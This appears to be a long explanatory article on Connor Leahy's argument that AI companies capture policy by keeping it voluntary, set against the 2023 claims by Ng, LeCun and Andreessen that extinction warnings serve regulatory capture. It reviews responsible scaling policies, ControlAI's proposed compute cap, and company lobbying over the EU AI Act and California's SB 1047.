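# Connor Leahy's reply to the claim that AI extinction talk serves regulatory capture

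## What Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and others alleged in 2023

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences regulation to serve itself instead of the public. In 2023 several well-known technologists accused artificial intelligence (AI) companies of attempting this by spreading fear that AI could kill every human being, so that alarmed governments would pass rules that smaller rivals could not meet. Connor Leahy, then chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, agreed that the companies were trying to capture policy, but said they were doing so by keeping it voluntary.

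### Background

On 30 May 2023, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who founded the modern field, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. No executives from Meta signed, as a forum post announcing the *Statement on AI Extinction* noted the same day.

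Earlier that month Altman had testified before the US Senate and asked for regulation, including a licensing scheme for powerful models. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, quotes him assuring the senators that OpenAI did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, but adding that "we still need them to comply with things". President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October, and by then the British government had invited ministers and companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park at the start of November. The sharpest accusations came that same week.

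The accusers drew on an old idea in economics. George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In the standard case, established firms support demanding requirements, such as licences, because newcomers cannot afford them. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which an industry obtains rules too weak to bind it, or no rules at all. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, covers both cases by defining capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Failed lobbying is not capture under this definition, and neither is a bad law that industry did not influence. The paper observes that most commentators on AI have only the standard case in mind, whereas the experts interviewed for it in early 2024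 mostly worried about weak or absent rules.

### The accusations

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the charge at length on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) borrowed a distinction that economists draw from American alcohol prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while "Bootleggers" profited from the ban on legal sales. According to Andreessen, the Bootleggers in AI are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" sheltered from startups and open source. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent. Reformers had wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, but those banks grew larger after the law passed.

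Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, took up the theme at a conference in Los Angeles in September. He described how Verizon and Comcast had lobbied for Pennsylvania state laws that protected them from a young company offering cities cheap wireless internet. Turning to AI, he said the firms hurrying to meet officials were "spreading a negative open-source message" because they knew open source was their biggest threat. In this debate "open source" mostly means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. As Mollman reports it, Gurley's complaint was about the message on open source, not talk of extinction.

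In an interview with the *Financial Times* before the summit, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, warned of regulatory capture under the guise of safety and called the idea that AI might annihilate humanity "preposterous". The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* summarises the interview. The most specific accusation came on 29 October, in a post on X. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had written that "snark and corporate lobbying" could not refute the arguments for extinction risk. LeCun answered that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were trying to capture the regulation of the industry. In the same post, which DailyAI reproduces, he instead accused Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio of giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. Two days later he told Hinton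 that this help was inadvertent. LeCun argued that if the lobbying worked, a handful of companies would control AI and with it people's "entire digital diet".

Andrew Ng made a similar allegation in the *Australian Financial Review* on 30 October. Ng, who had co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman at Stanford, said some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists then used this fear as a weapon. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) pointed out that Ng, unlike LeCun, did not accuse any company by name. Hinton replied that his leaving Google to speak freely about the danger did not fit the theory, and Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture.

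Ng called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" but supported "thoughtful regulation", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023). Two weeks later, in the letter to readers *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng argued that governments should regulate applications, such as a medical device that talks to patients, but not the underlying model that engineers train. Ng praised the European Union's draft AI Act for its treatment of software that sorts job applications, and criticised the reporting duties it would place on the developers of general models. On 1 November, LeCun likewise accepted rules for deployed products but opposed rules for research and development, especially limits on computing power. People who fear extinction think the danger lies in the model itself, so a rule that starts to apply only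 when someone sells a product would come too late for the risk they describe.

Other critics also suspected the companies' motives but described a different mechanism. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote on the day of the extinction statement that the industry was shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said that large companies were using the idea to promote their products and strengthen their position. Neither complaint depends on strict rules being passed. A company that distracts the public from present harms gains most if no rules follow, so Bender and Whittaker are closer to Leahy's view of the companies than to Andreessen's.

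### Four claims in one charge

In its popular form the charge runs together four claims, and each can be true or false whatever the others are:

1. The companies do not believe their own warnings.
2. The warnings lead governments to adopt strict rules.
3. Strict rules favour established companies over newcomers and open-weight developers.
4. The danger is therefore not real.

The accusers differed on whether people warning of extinction believed what they said. LeCun wrote on 31 October that at least one large technology company was "not lying about AI existential risk", which implies that others were. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng (2023) accepted that many people who worry about extinction are sincere, but said that others have money or attention to gain. The best evidence for sincerity dates from February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, when Altman called superhuman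 machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman then had no model to sell and no open-weight competitor to shut out. This does not settle what Altman believed in 2023, with a company to protect. But the capture argument does not require insincerity, since an executive may fear a technology and still prefer the regulation that suits the firm.

Ng's own reporting counts against part of the claim that warnings of extinction produce strict rules. After talking to senior American officials in November 2023, Ng wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* that few of them took extinction seriously and that the subject tended to provoke eye-rolls. They worried about disinformation, and one faction wanted to keep foreign adversaries from getting open models. If Washington had restricted open-weight models that winter, fear of extinction would have been a poor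 explanation. Ng thought European officials were more receptive to the warnings. The Bletchley Park summit also imposed little that was binding. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023) reports that 28 countries signed a policy paper and that companies agreed, without binding force, to let governments test models before release.

The economics behind the third claim are sound within limits. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, test reports and someone to deal with the regulator whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million. That cost therefore takes a smaller share of revenue as the firm grows. A duty costing $5 million would take half the revenue of a startup with $10 million and 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion. Aswin Prabhakar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made this argument in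 TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. He added that open-source contributors may stop sharing their models if the law holds developers responsible for what strangers do with them.

The two arguments describe rules that would help different companies. Fixed costs favour big firms over small ones, while liability for misuse favours firms that keep their models closed over firms that release them. Meta in 2023 was both very big and committed to releasing its models. The strength of either effect depends on how a rule is drafted, so only some strict rules favour incumbents. A rule that applies only above a high threshold of computing power spares startups, and Prabhakar himself suggested exceptions for open-source projects.

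The last claim does not follow even if everything before it is granted. Suppose a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger existed. Its warning is then equally likely in either case, so hearing it should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the risk. Proof that well-informed insiders privately thought the risk was nil would be some evidence of safety, because they know the systems. But it would not refute the technical arguments or discredit the judgement of people such as Bengio, who had no AI company to protect. Nor would proof that executives were sincere establish that the danger is real, since they could still be wrong.

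The accusers mostly knew that impugning motives was not enough. Andreessen conceded this, allowed that the Baptists may be right even while Bootleggers exploit them, and argued separately that software has no goals of its own. Ng also objected that the extinction scenarios were "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". A year later, in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024), he again listed the incentives for spreading fear, but wrote that anyone's motives are hard to guess and that arguments of substance carry the most weight.

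### Which executives spread the fear

The charge that extinction warnings serve "Big Tech" also assumes that the heads of the big technology companies were issuing them. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked whether they were in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, in December 2024, and gathered the full quotations in a companion piece there. The table draws on both.

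| Company | Executive | Position on extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | January 2023: the worst case is "lights out for all of us". November 2023: does not expect extinction |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | October 2023: 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, misuse and conflict included |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | May 2023: signed the extinction statement |
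| Google | Sundar Pichai | April 2023: named loss of control as a possible downside |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | February 2023: runaway AI would be "a real problem". June 2023: "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid. April 2024: no such risk from the coming year's work |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, Andy Jassy | Bezos in 2018: "overhyped". Jassy's 2024 letter to shareholders: silent |
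| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | November 2023: has never worried about the technology |
| Apple | Tim Cook | June 2023: called for regulation, did not answer on extinction |

Elon Musk was the only sitting head of a very large technology firm whom Lovely found saying outright that AI threatens human existence. Some people in less senior positions also warned of the risk, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the 2023 statement. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014, with LeCun among the guests, to try to talk him out of such warnings. Zuckerberg feared that they would lead lawmakers to see companies like Facebook as dangerous and regulate them.

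The disagreement has continued. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the statement, still put the odds of extinction above zero in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has made the accusation himself. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* reported in January 2026 that he had asked why the people who warn of doom were urging governments to write rules that would "suffocate startups".

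Lovely infers that the fear does not serve the industry, because more of its leaders would spread it if it did. This argument is persuasive against a charge aimed at the whole industry but weaker against one aimed at particular companies, whose interests differ. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains a model and loses if training slows, while a developer of closed models might gain from limits on open ones. A parent company can also benefit from a subsidiary's warnings without issuing its own, as Google could from DeepMind's. LeCun's post named three men, all of whom had signed the statement. Even among them, the trend fits the theory poorly. Altman did not mention extinction when senators asked about the worst case under oath in May 2023, and by November 2024 Amodei was saying that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". If they had been using fear to obtain strict rules, they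 were abandoning it just as legislators began to write some.

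## Leahy's answer that companies capture policy by keeping it voluntary

Connor Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built language models and released them for anyone to download, and later founded Conjecture to work on making AI controllable. By October 2023 he had launched ControlAI, a campaign for governments to halt the most advanced AI development. He thought the leading companies wanted governments that autumn to let them go on regulating themselves.

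### The Guardian interview

In the Guardian's *Sunak’s global AI safety summit risks achieving very little, warns tech boss* (2023), published online on 20 October, twelve days before the Bletchley Park summit, Leahy accused powerful technology companies of trying to "capture" the meeting. He was one of about 100 people invited. He objected to an item on the published agenda called "responsible capability scaling", the idea that companies should follow a set of guidelines when developing their most advanced models.

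*AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023), the version printed the next day, reports Leahy's argument that companies offer to follow safety policies they wrote themselves. Governments then adopt this voluntary arrangement as their own approach. Politicians can say they have done something, although in Leahy's words "the actual policy is nothing", and the companies continue developing AI almost unchecked. Leahy wanted a complete moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks.

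Ng thought fear of extinction would push governments into strict rules. Leahy thinks it creates pressure to act, which a voluntary policy relieves before anyone drafts a law. A company could therefore warn sincerely of catastrophe and still profit from the mildest response.

Leahy also cited Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent estimate. He treats the number as an admission, whereas under Ng's argument it would be marketing. If the head of a company believes the odds are that bad and keeps building, that company should not be the one to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The argument works even if the figure is only a guess, because it depends on what Amodei believes and does. But it requires taking Amodei at his word, which the accusers were reluctant to do.

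The interview came nine days before LeCun's post and ten days before Ng's remarks, so Leahy was not replying to either man, though his argument addresses the substance of theirs.

Hinton and Hassabis, who did reply, defended themselves on other grounds. Hinton left his post at Google in order to speak, which is good evidence that he is sincere but no evidence about executives who stayed in their jobs. Hassabis would presumably have denied the charge whether or not it was true. Leahy's answer has the advantage that anyone can check it against what the companies ask governments to do.

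### The case against responsible scaling policies

The policies that Leahy attacked were about a month old. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, explained the concept in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023. Under such a policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. Anthropic published its own policy the same month.

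Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, made ControlAI's case against the idea in a paper written for the summit. Leahy was not an author, though Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture as well as ControlAI. Miotti and Wasil mainly object to where a scaling policy places the burden of proof, since development continues until testers find a dangerous capability. In nuclear power and other hazardous industries, the company must first show that its plans are safe. The two approaches differ most when nobody knows whether a system is dangerous, because only a scaling policy then allows the next step. Miotti and Wasil add that tests cannot be relied on to decide when to stop, since no one has a complete list of dangerous capabilities or reliable ways to detect them.

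Miotti and Wasil also object that nobody can enforce the policies. A company chooses its own level of acceptable risk, and the frameworks even allowed it to break its commitments if it judged that a less careful competitor posed too great a danger. They argue that if a test does find something alarming, the safeguards needed do not exist, and they note that Anthropic admitted it did not yet know what protections its more advanced future systems would require.

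The further objection that the policies contain no concrete commitments goes too far. METR designed the policies to name conditions for stopping, and a policy that names none falls short of that design. The objection about enforcement is harder to answer, and METR did not try to, since it wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It described the policies as a first step that companies worried about safety could take by themselves.

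Both sides agreed that voluntary policies were not enough, but they disagreed about whether such policies would lead to law or replace it. Legislators can copy a policy that a company has already tested, but they may also see it as a reason to wait. If the policies are a first step toward law, companies that have adopted them should at least tolerate laws that make the same promises compulsory.

The summit went much as Leahy had predicted. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found few details behind the early access to models that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced. Miotti and Wasil had defined insufficient, adequate and excellent outcomes in advance, and an outcome was insufficient if it endorsed voluntary measures and relied on companies to govern themselves. Critics of monopoly power who doubted the extinction risk reached a similar verdict. The Guardian's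 *Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth* called existential risks far-fetched and complained that the summit offered nothing meaningful on reining in dominant corporations.

A correct prediction does not prove capture, however, because something other than the industry's influence may have produced the result. Sunak had said publicly the week before that Britain would not rush to regulate, and a government hoping to attract AI investment had its own reasons for restraint. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also saw value in the voluntary part. In *On the UK summit*, he counted the safety policies as the area of strong substance. All the biggest developers, even Meta, had published one, so outsiders could now compare them.

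### A cap on computing power and a single AGI project

Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are individual calculations by a computer. They proposed two thresholds. Above the higher threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, or roughly the size of ChatGPT, all private development would be illegal. Between the two, a company could proceed only if it convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. The rules would not apply below the lower threshold, which they did not specify.

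Work above the cap would take place only inside a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, staffed by scientists from the countries that signed a treaty. MAGIC would be the world's only AGI project. It would set the thresholds and maintain a "kill switch" that let governments stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. Miotti and Wasil hoped that most major AI powers would sign within a year of the summit, but none did.

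Anyone worried about open-weight models has good reason to object to this plan. A common approximation for the computation used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which a model learns. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so it used about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap. A Llama 3 model of the same size, released the following April, learned from about 15 trillion tokens. It used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit, so Meta could not lawfully have trained it under the plan.

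Even between the two thresholds, open-weight developers would be worse off than closed ones. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off if a regulator tells it to, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Producing the safety evidence would be another fixed cost that favours large firms. Miotti and Wasil concede that experts do not yet know how to produce such evidence, so the middle tier might be empty at first.

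The plan would still have done little to protect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from competition. It would have banned the next models their growth depended on and given the most valuable part of their business to a public body. Established firms could gain if the cap applied only to new training and let them keep selling larger models they already had. A government could prevent this by applying the cap to existing models too. Otherwise, the accusation that the plan protects incumbents would have some merit.

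Concentration of power is a more serious problem. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to build the most powerful systems, and it would set the limit on what everyone else could build. Miotti and Wasil expected it to revise that limit as new techniques got more capability from the same computing power, so the ban could expand. A public monopoly can also be captured by its staff or its strongest member states.

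The plan's supporters can point out that power over advanced AI was already concentrated. Only a few companies could afford to train frontier models in 2023, and they answered to owners and investors. A treaty body would at least answer to governments, some of them elected. Whether that is an improvement depends on how large one thinks the danger is. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is negligible would see no safety benefit in accepting a monopoly, while someone who accepts Amodei's range might think even a badly run consortium is safer than a race.

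### The dispute among people who fear extinction

On 24 October, four days after the interview, Leahy criticised his own allies in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), written with Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded Conjecture with him. They wrote that many people working on AI safety believed privately that "in a saner world, all AGI progress should have already stopped", but publicly endorsed responsible scaling because it sounded more reasonable. Leahy and Alfour called this lying for personal gain. As a result of these endorsements, Amodei could present a moratorium as an extreme position, and politicians heard that even safety experts accepted further scaling.

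The post adds a role for independent experts, which the newspaper interview's argument about capture lacks. Companies could not easily persuade ministers by themselves that voluntary policies were adequate, but independent experts could vouch for them. Ng suspected that people exaggerated the danger for gain, whereas Leahy and Alfour wrote that many company leaders say in private that AGI progress should stop, but don't say so in public because it would hurt them in the race. They named no such leader, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

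The post mainly targeted Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and accused him of "the loudest silence". Christiano did state his position, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and that a durable, enforced global pause that included hardware would reduce risk further than even very good policies. But he thought such a pause would have significant drawbacks and be politically difficult, and he believed a very good scaling policy could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A reader called that figure "wild", since outcomes may depend mostly on how hard AI is to control.

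Other critics objected to the word "lying". On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Leahy and Gabe also posted the essay, one critic compared the scaling policies to a minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it can pass, without deceiving anyone. The comparison holds only if the campaigner says, when asked, that $20 would be better. A participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, who had moved to Washington, agreed that when people don't state their beliefs, it is harder for others to be honest, but thought that framing the issue as lying and cowardice was "off".

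Another commenter on the post gave rough estimates of the chance of doom, warning that they were not well considered. The estimates were 35 per cent by default, 25 per cent if an executive order paused scaling in 2024, 5 per cent if a good regulator enforced something like a scaling policy by law, and 3 per cent with a full international pause lasting ten years or more. These estimates conflict with Leahy's position on whether a moratorium is necessary, but they don't support voluntary policies, because the 5 per cent estimate assumes that the requirements are law.

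Leahy's argument also depends on the executives he was attacking. He could quote Amodei's estimate only because Amodei had stated it publicly. If Meta and Nvidia had led the field in 2023, the leading companies' executives would have dismissed the danger, and campaigners for a moratorium would have found it harder to be heard.

Christiano has since moved some way towards a pause. In November 2026 he argued that companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That is narrower than what Leahy wants, because the pause would end when security improves. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking as a private citizen.

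### What Leahy thinks drives the companies

At a conference in London in April 2024, Leahy compared relying on large technology firms to police AI with turning to "oil companies to solve climate change", as Pringle (2024) reported in *Asking Big Tech to police AI*. The comparison suggests a simple profit motive, but *The Compendium*, a long essay he published with Alfour, Miotti and two others in October 2024, gives the leading role in the race to "utopists", who want to build AGI because they believe it will let them bring about a better world. On this account, large technology companies joined them to protect their own dominance, and an executive can believe in the danger and still oppose a law because they are convinced that somebody worse will otherwise build AGI first.

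Leahy has cited both motives in interviews since then. In Everlast AI's German-language interview *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*, he says many people at the companies are transhumanists who want AI to improve or replace humans, and who take the idea as seriously as a religion. He also says that company valuations assume all work will be automated. Ashby (2026), in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, summarises his explanation more bluntly, saying that rising share values drive the race. In another 2026 interview, Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he said the companies "do not care about safety or security", after describing most of their engineers as normal people who do not want to hurt anyone.

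These statements are not fully consistent. An executive who privately wants a halt would welcome a treaty that bound every competitor, while one who does not care would see it as a loss. The argument about capture holds in both cases, because either executive would resist a rule that bound only their own company. But the difference matters for policy, because if Leahy was right in 2023 about what executives say in private, some of them ought to support a ban that covered everyone.

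Leahy now wants countries to make it a crime to try to build superintelligence, AI vastly more competent than humans at almost everything, and to regulate steps towards it, such as AI systems that design their successors. *Taking control* used a number, but ControlAI now borrows a definition from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. As Leahy paraphrases it, the definition covers autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. He says it is deliberately broad because nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. The definition would spare many open-weight models that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would prohibit. A fixed cap is cruder but harder to manipulate. Under the definition, officials would have to decide which systems qualify, and companies with good lawyers and access to those officials are well placed to influence such decisions.

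ControlAI still argues that a company can abandon its own rules whenever they become inconvenient. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge and Miotti (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold. The week before, ControlAI had covered OpenAI's announcement that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework. Others at OpenAI may still do the team's work, but the company was able to reorganise it without asking anyone, which is what Miotti and Wasil had objected to in 2023.

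### Leahy's own interests

If motives count against the companies, they count against Leahy too. In 2023 he ran Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company, and public alarm could bring it customers, investors and attention. A law requiring proof of safety would have created demand for the kind of research Conjecture did. A ban on very large training runs would have harmed it far less than OpenAI or Google. Miotti's two affiliations also show how closely the company and the campaign were connected.

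The defenders of scaling policies also had interests, often larger ones. Holden Karnofsky, who spent months helping to get the policies adopted, disclosed in *We're not ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Readers may discount either man's view because of his interests, but those interests don't refute it.

Leahy's career gives some evidence against a purely commercial motive. By his own account, he left open-source work because the people he worked with were not fundamentally interested in whether it was safe. He led Conjecture until 2026, shut it down because there was not enough money for safety research, and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit. He kept asking for a ban after he no longer had a company that could profit from one. Campaigners do depend on continued public belief in the danger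 for donations and influence. This gives Leahy a reason to predict catastrophe sooner and more confidently than the evidence allows, but no obvious reason to misdescribe what the companies lobby for, which others can check.

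## Evidence that AI companies lobby against binding rules

If Leahy was right, AI companies would resist any rule that a state can enforce, however dangerous they say AI is. When he made the argument in October 2023, the public evidence came mainly from Brussels, where journalists had already obtained documents on OpenAI's lobbying. The American bills came later, so the companies' responses to them test his prediction.

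### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. It would ban a few uses of AI and place strict duties on uses it classed as high-risk. By 2022, lawmakers were debating whether general-purpose systems, which customers can adapt to many tasks, should also count as high-risk. Developers of these systems would then have faced requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

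OpenAI privately lobbied the EU to weaken its proposed AI rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reconstructs the company's requests from documents released under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and that September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, by itself, "is not a high-risk system". OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass as human work, and to exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions. It also asked to be allowed to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for officials to reassess it, which is a reasonable request that a company in favour of regulation might also make.

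The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted. Parliament also dropped earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and gave developers of "foundation models", large models that other products are built on, a shorter list of duties. The documents don't prove that OpenAI caused these changes, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing. They also don't prove that Altman's call for licensing was insincere, because a company can want permits for a few very powerful models and still object to heavy duties on every chatbot. But OpenAI's paper described the company's safety measures at length and appeared to suggest that they were enough. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summarised its message as "trust us to self-regulate", which is close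 to what Leahy said four months later.

In November 2023, a few weeks after Leahy's interview, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* added evidence on the other companies. The observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but it quotes the companies' own position papers. Microsoft asked lawmakers to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Meta sent member states a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that Microsoft staff had pressed her for voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones.

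Microsoft also told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Ng took the same position that autumn.

The companies disagreed on some points. In October 2023 the negotiators were considering regular outside audits for a top tier of "very capable" models. Google asked them to reject this tier, while Microsoft proposed that the Act cover only the most capable models. Microsoft's proposal would have exempted its own smaller models, but also nearly every startup and open-weight developer, so it is hard to see it as an attempt to shut them out. Some startups also resisted the rules. The French government, which had high hopes for Mistral, a company of 18 people, called the proposed duties too stringent, and France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models in the last weeks of the talks.

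The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The final Act places some duties on all developers of general-purpose models. Developers whose models pose systemic risks, which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, must also assess and reduce those risks. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says the deal severely weakened most binding obligations and left important safeguards to a voluntary Code of Practice. This understates what survived, because the code is one way of meeting legal duties, and the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover.

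OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute, a group Tegmark co-founded that campaigns for AI regulation, compiled the companies' policy positions in July 2025 and found no public information on Anthropic lobbying over the Act.

Lobbying continued after the AI Act became law. In *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compare the industry's requests with a Commission proposal to loosen the Act and other digital laws, and conclude that the proposal closely follows those requests.

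### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them that someone had spent more than $10 million modifying. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling disasters such as mass-casualty events, publish a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut down models they controlled. They would not have needed a licence, but the state attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules.

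SB 1047 is a good test of both Ng's theory and Leahy's. Its cost thresholds spared startups, but open-weight developers feared liability for misuse. If closed developers such as OpenAI and Google wanted safety rules that would hurt open-weight rivals, they could have supported this bill.

OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, saying that it favoured federal regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a clear federal framework would keep the United States ahead of China. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Google's registered position was "oppose unless amended", and Meta's was "concerns". Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent lawmakers long letters. The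 Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) notes that the companies wrote little in these letters about the bill's protections for whistleblowers, while opponents concentrated on its testing and safety requirements.

The preference for federal rules is defensible, since an engineered pandemic could spread beyond California. Anthropic, however, doubted that Congress would deal with catastrophic risks adequately. It first asked for amendments to the bill and got some of them, which helped to weaken a binding rule. The amended bill no longer created a new oversight division, and it limited what the state could do before harm occurred. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain.

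Musk endorsed the bill too, saying he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, urged the governor to sign.

Ng and LeCun campaigned against SB 1047, which put them on the same side as most of the large companies they had accused of wanting strict rules. Fortune (2024) lists both men among the bill's critics, along with large technology firms, venture capitalists, startups and open-source organisations. Ng argued in TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024) that the maker of an electric motor cannot guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb, so lawmakers should regulate the finished product, not the motor. He also thought the requirements were so confusing that developers would need "armies of lawyers", a cost that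 would fall hardest on free software.

LeCun, then at Meta, thought many supporters of the bill had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed this on inexperience and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". He was now arguing with some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who wanted a law that both companies opposed.

Ng repeated his accusation in TIME, writing that some makers of proprietary models had "lobbied intensely" for rules to cripple open source, again without naming any. After the bill failed, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (Ng, 2024) thanked LeCun, Andreessen and several others for helping to defeat it, but did not mention that OpenAI and Google had opposed it too. Ng could reply that a company may fight a state bill while seeking strict federal rules. Even so, if OpenAI and Google acted in their own interest, they must have expected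 this bill to hurt them more than any damage to open-weight rivals would help them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The first objection is an argument for a broader law, while the second is close to what Ng and the companies wanted. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had also spoken against the bill, so the companies were not the only ones who could have persuaded him.

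### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener introduced a much lighter bill, SB 53, in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. A violation can cost up to $1 million. Most leading companies had already published such plans, so their response to the bill would show whether they were willing to be legally bound by them.

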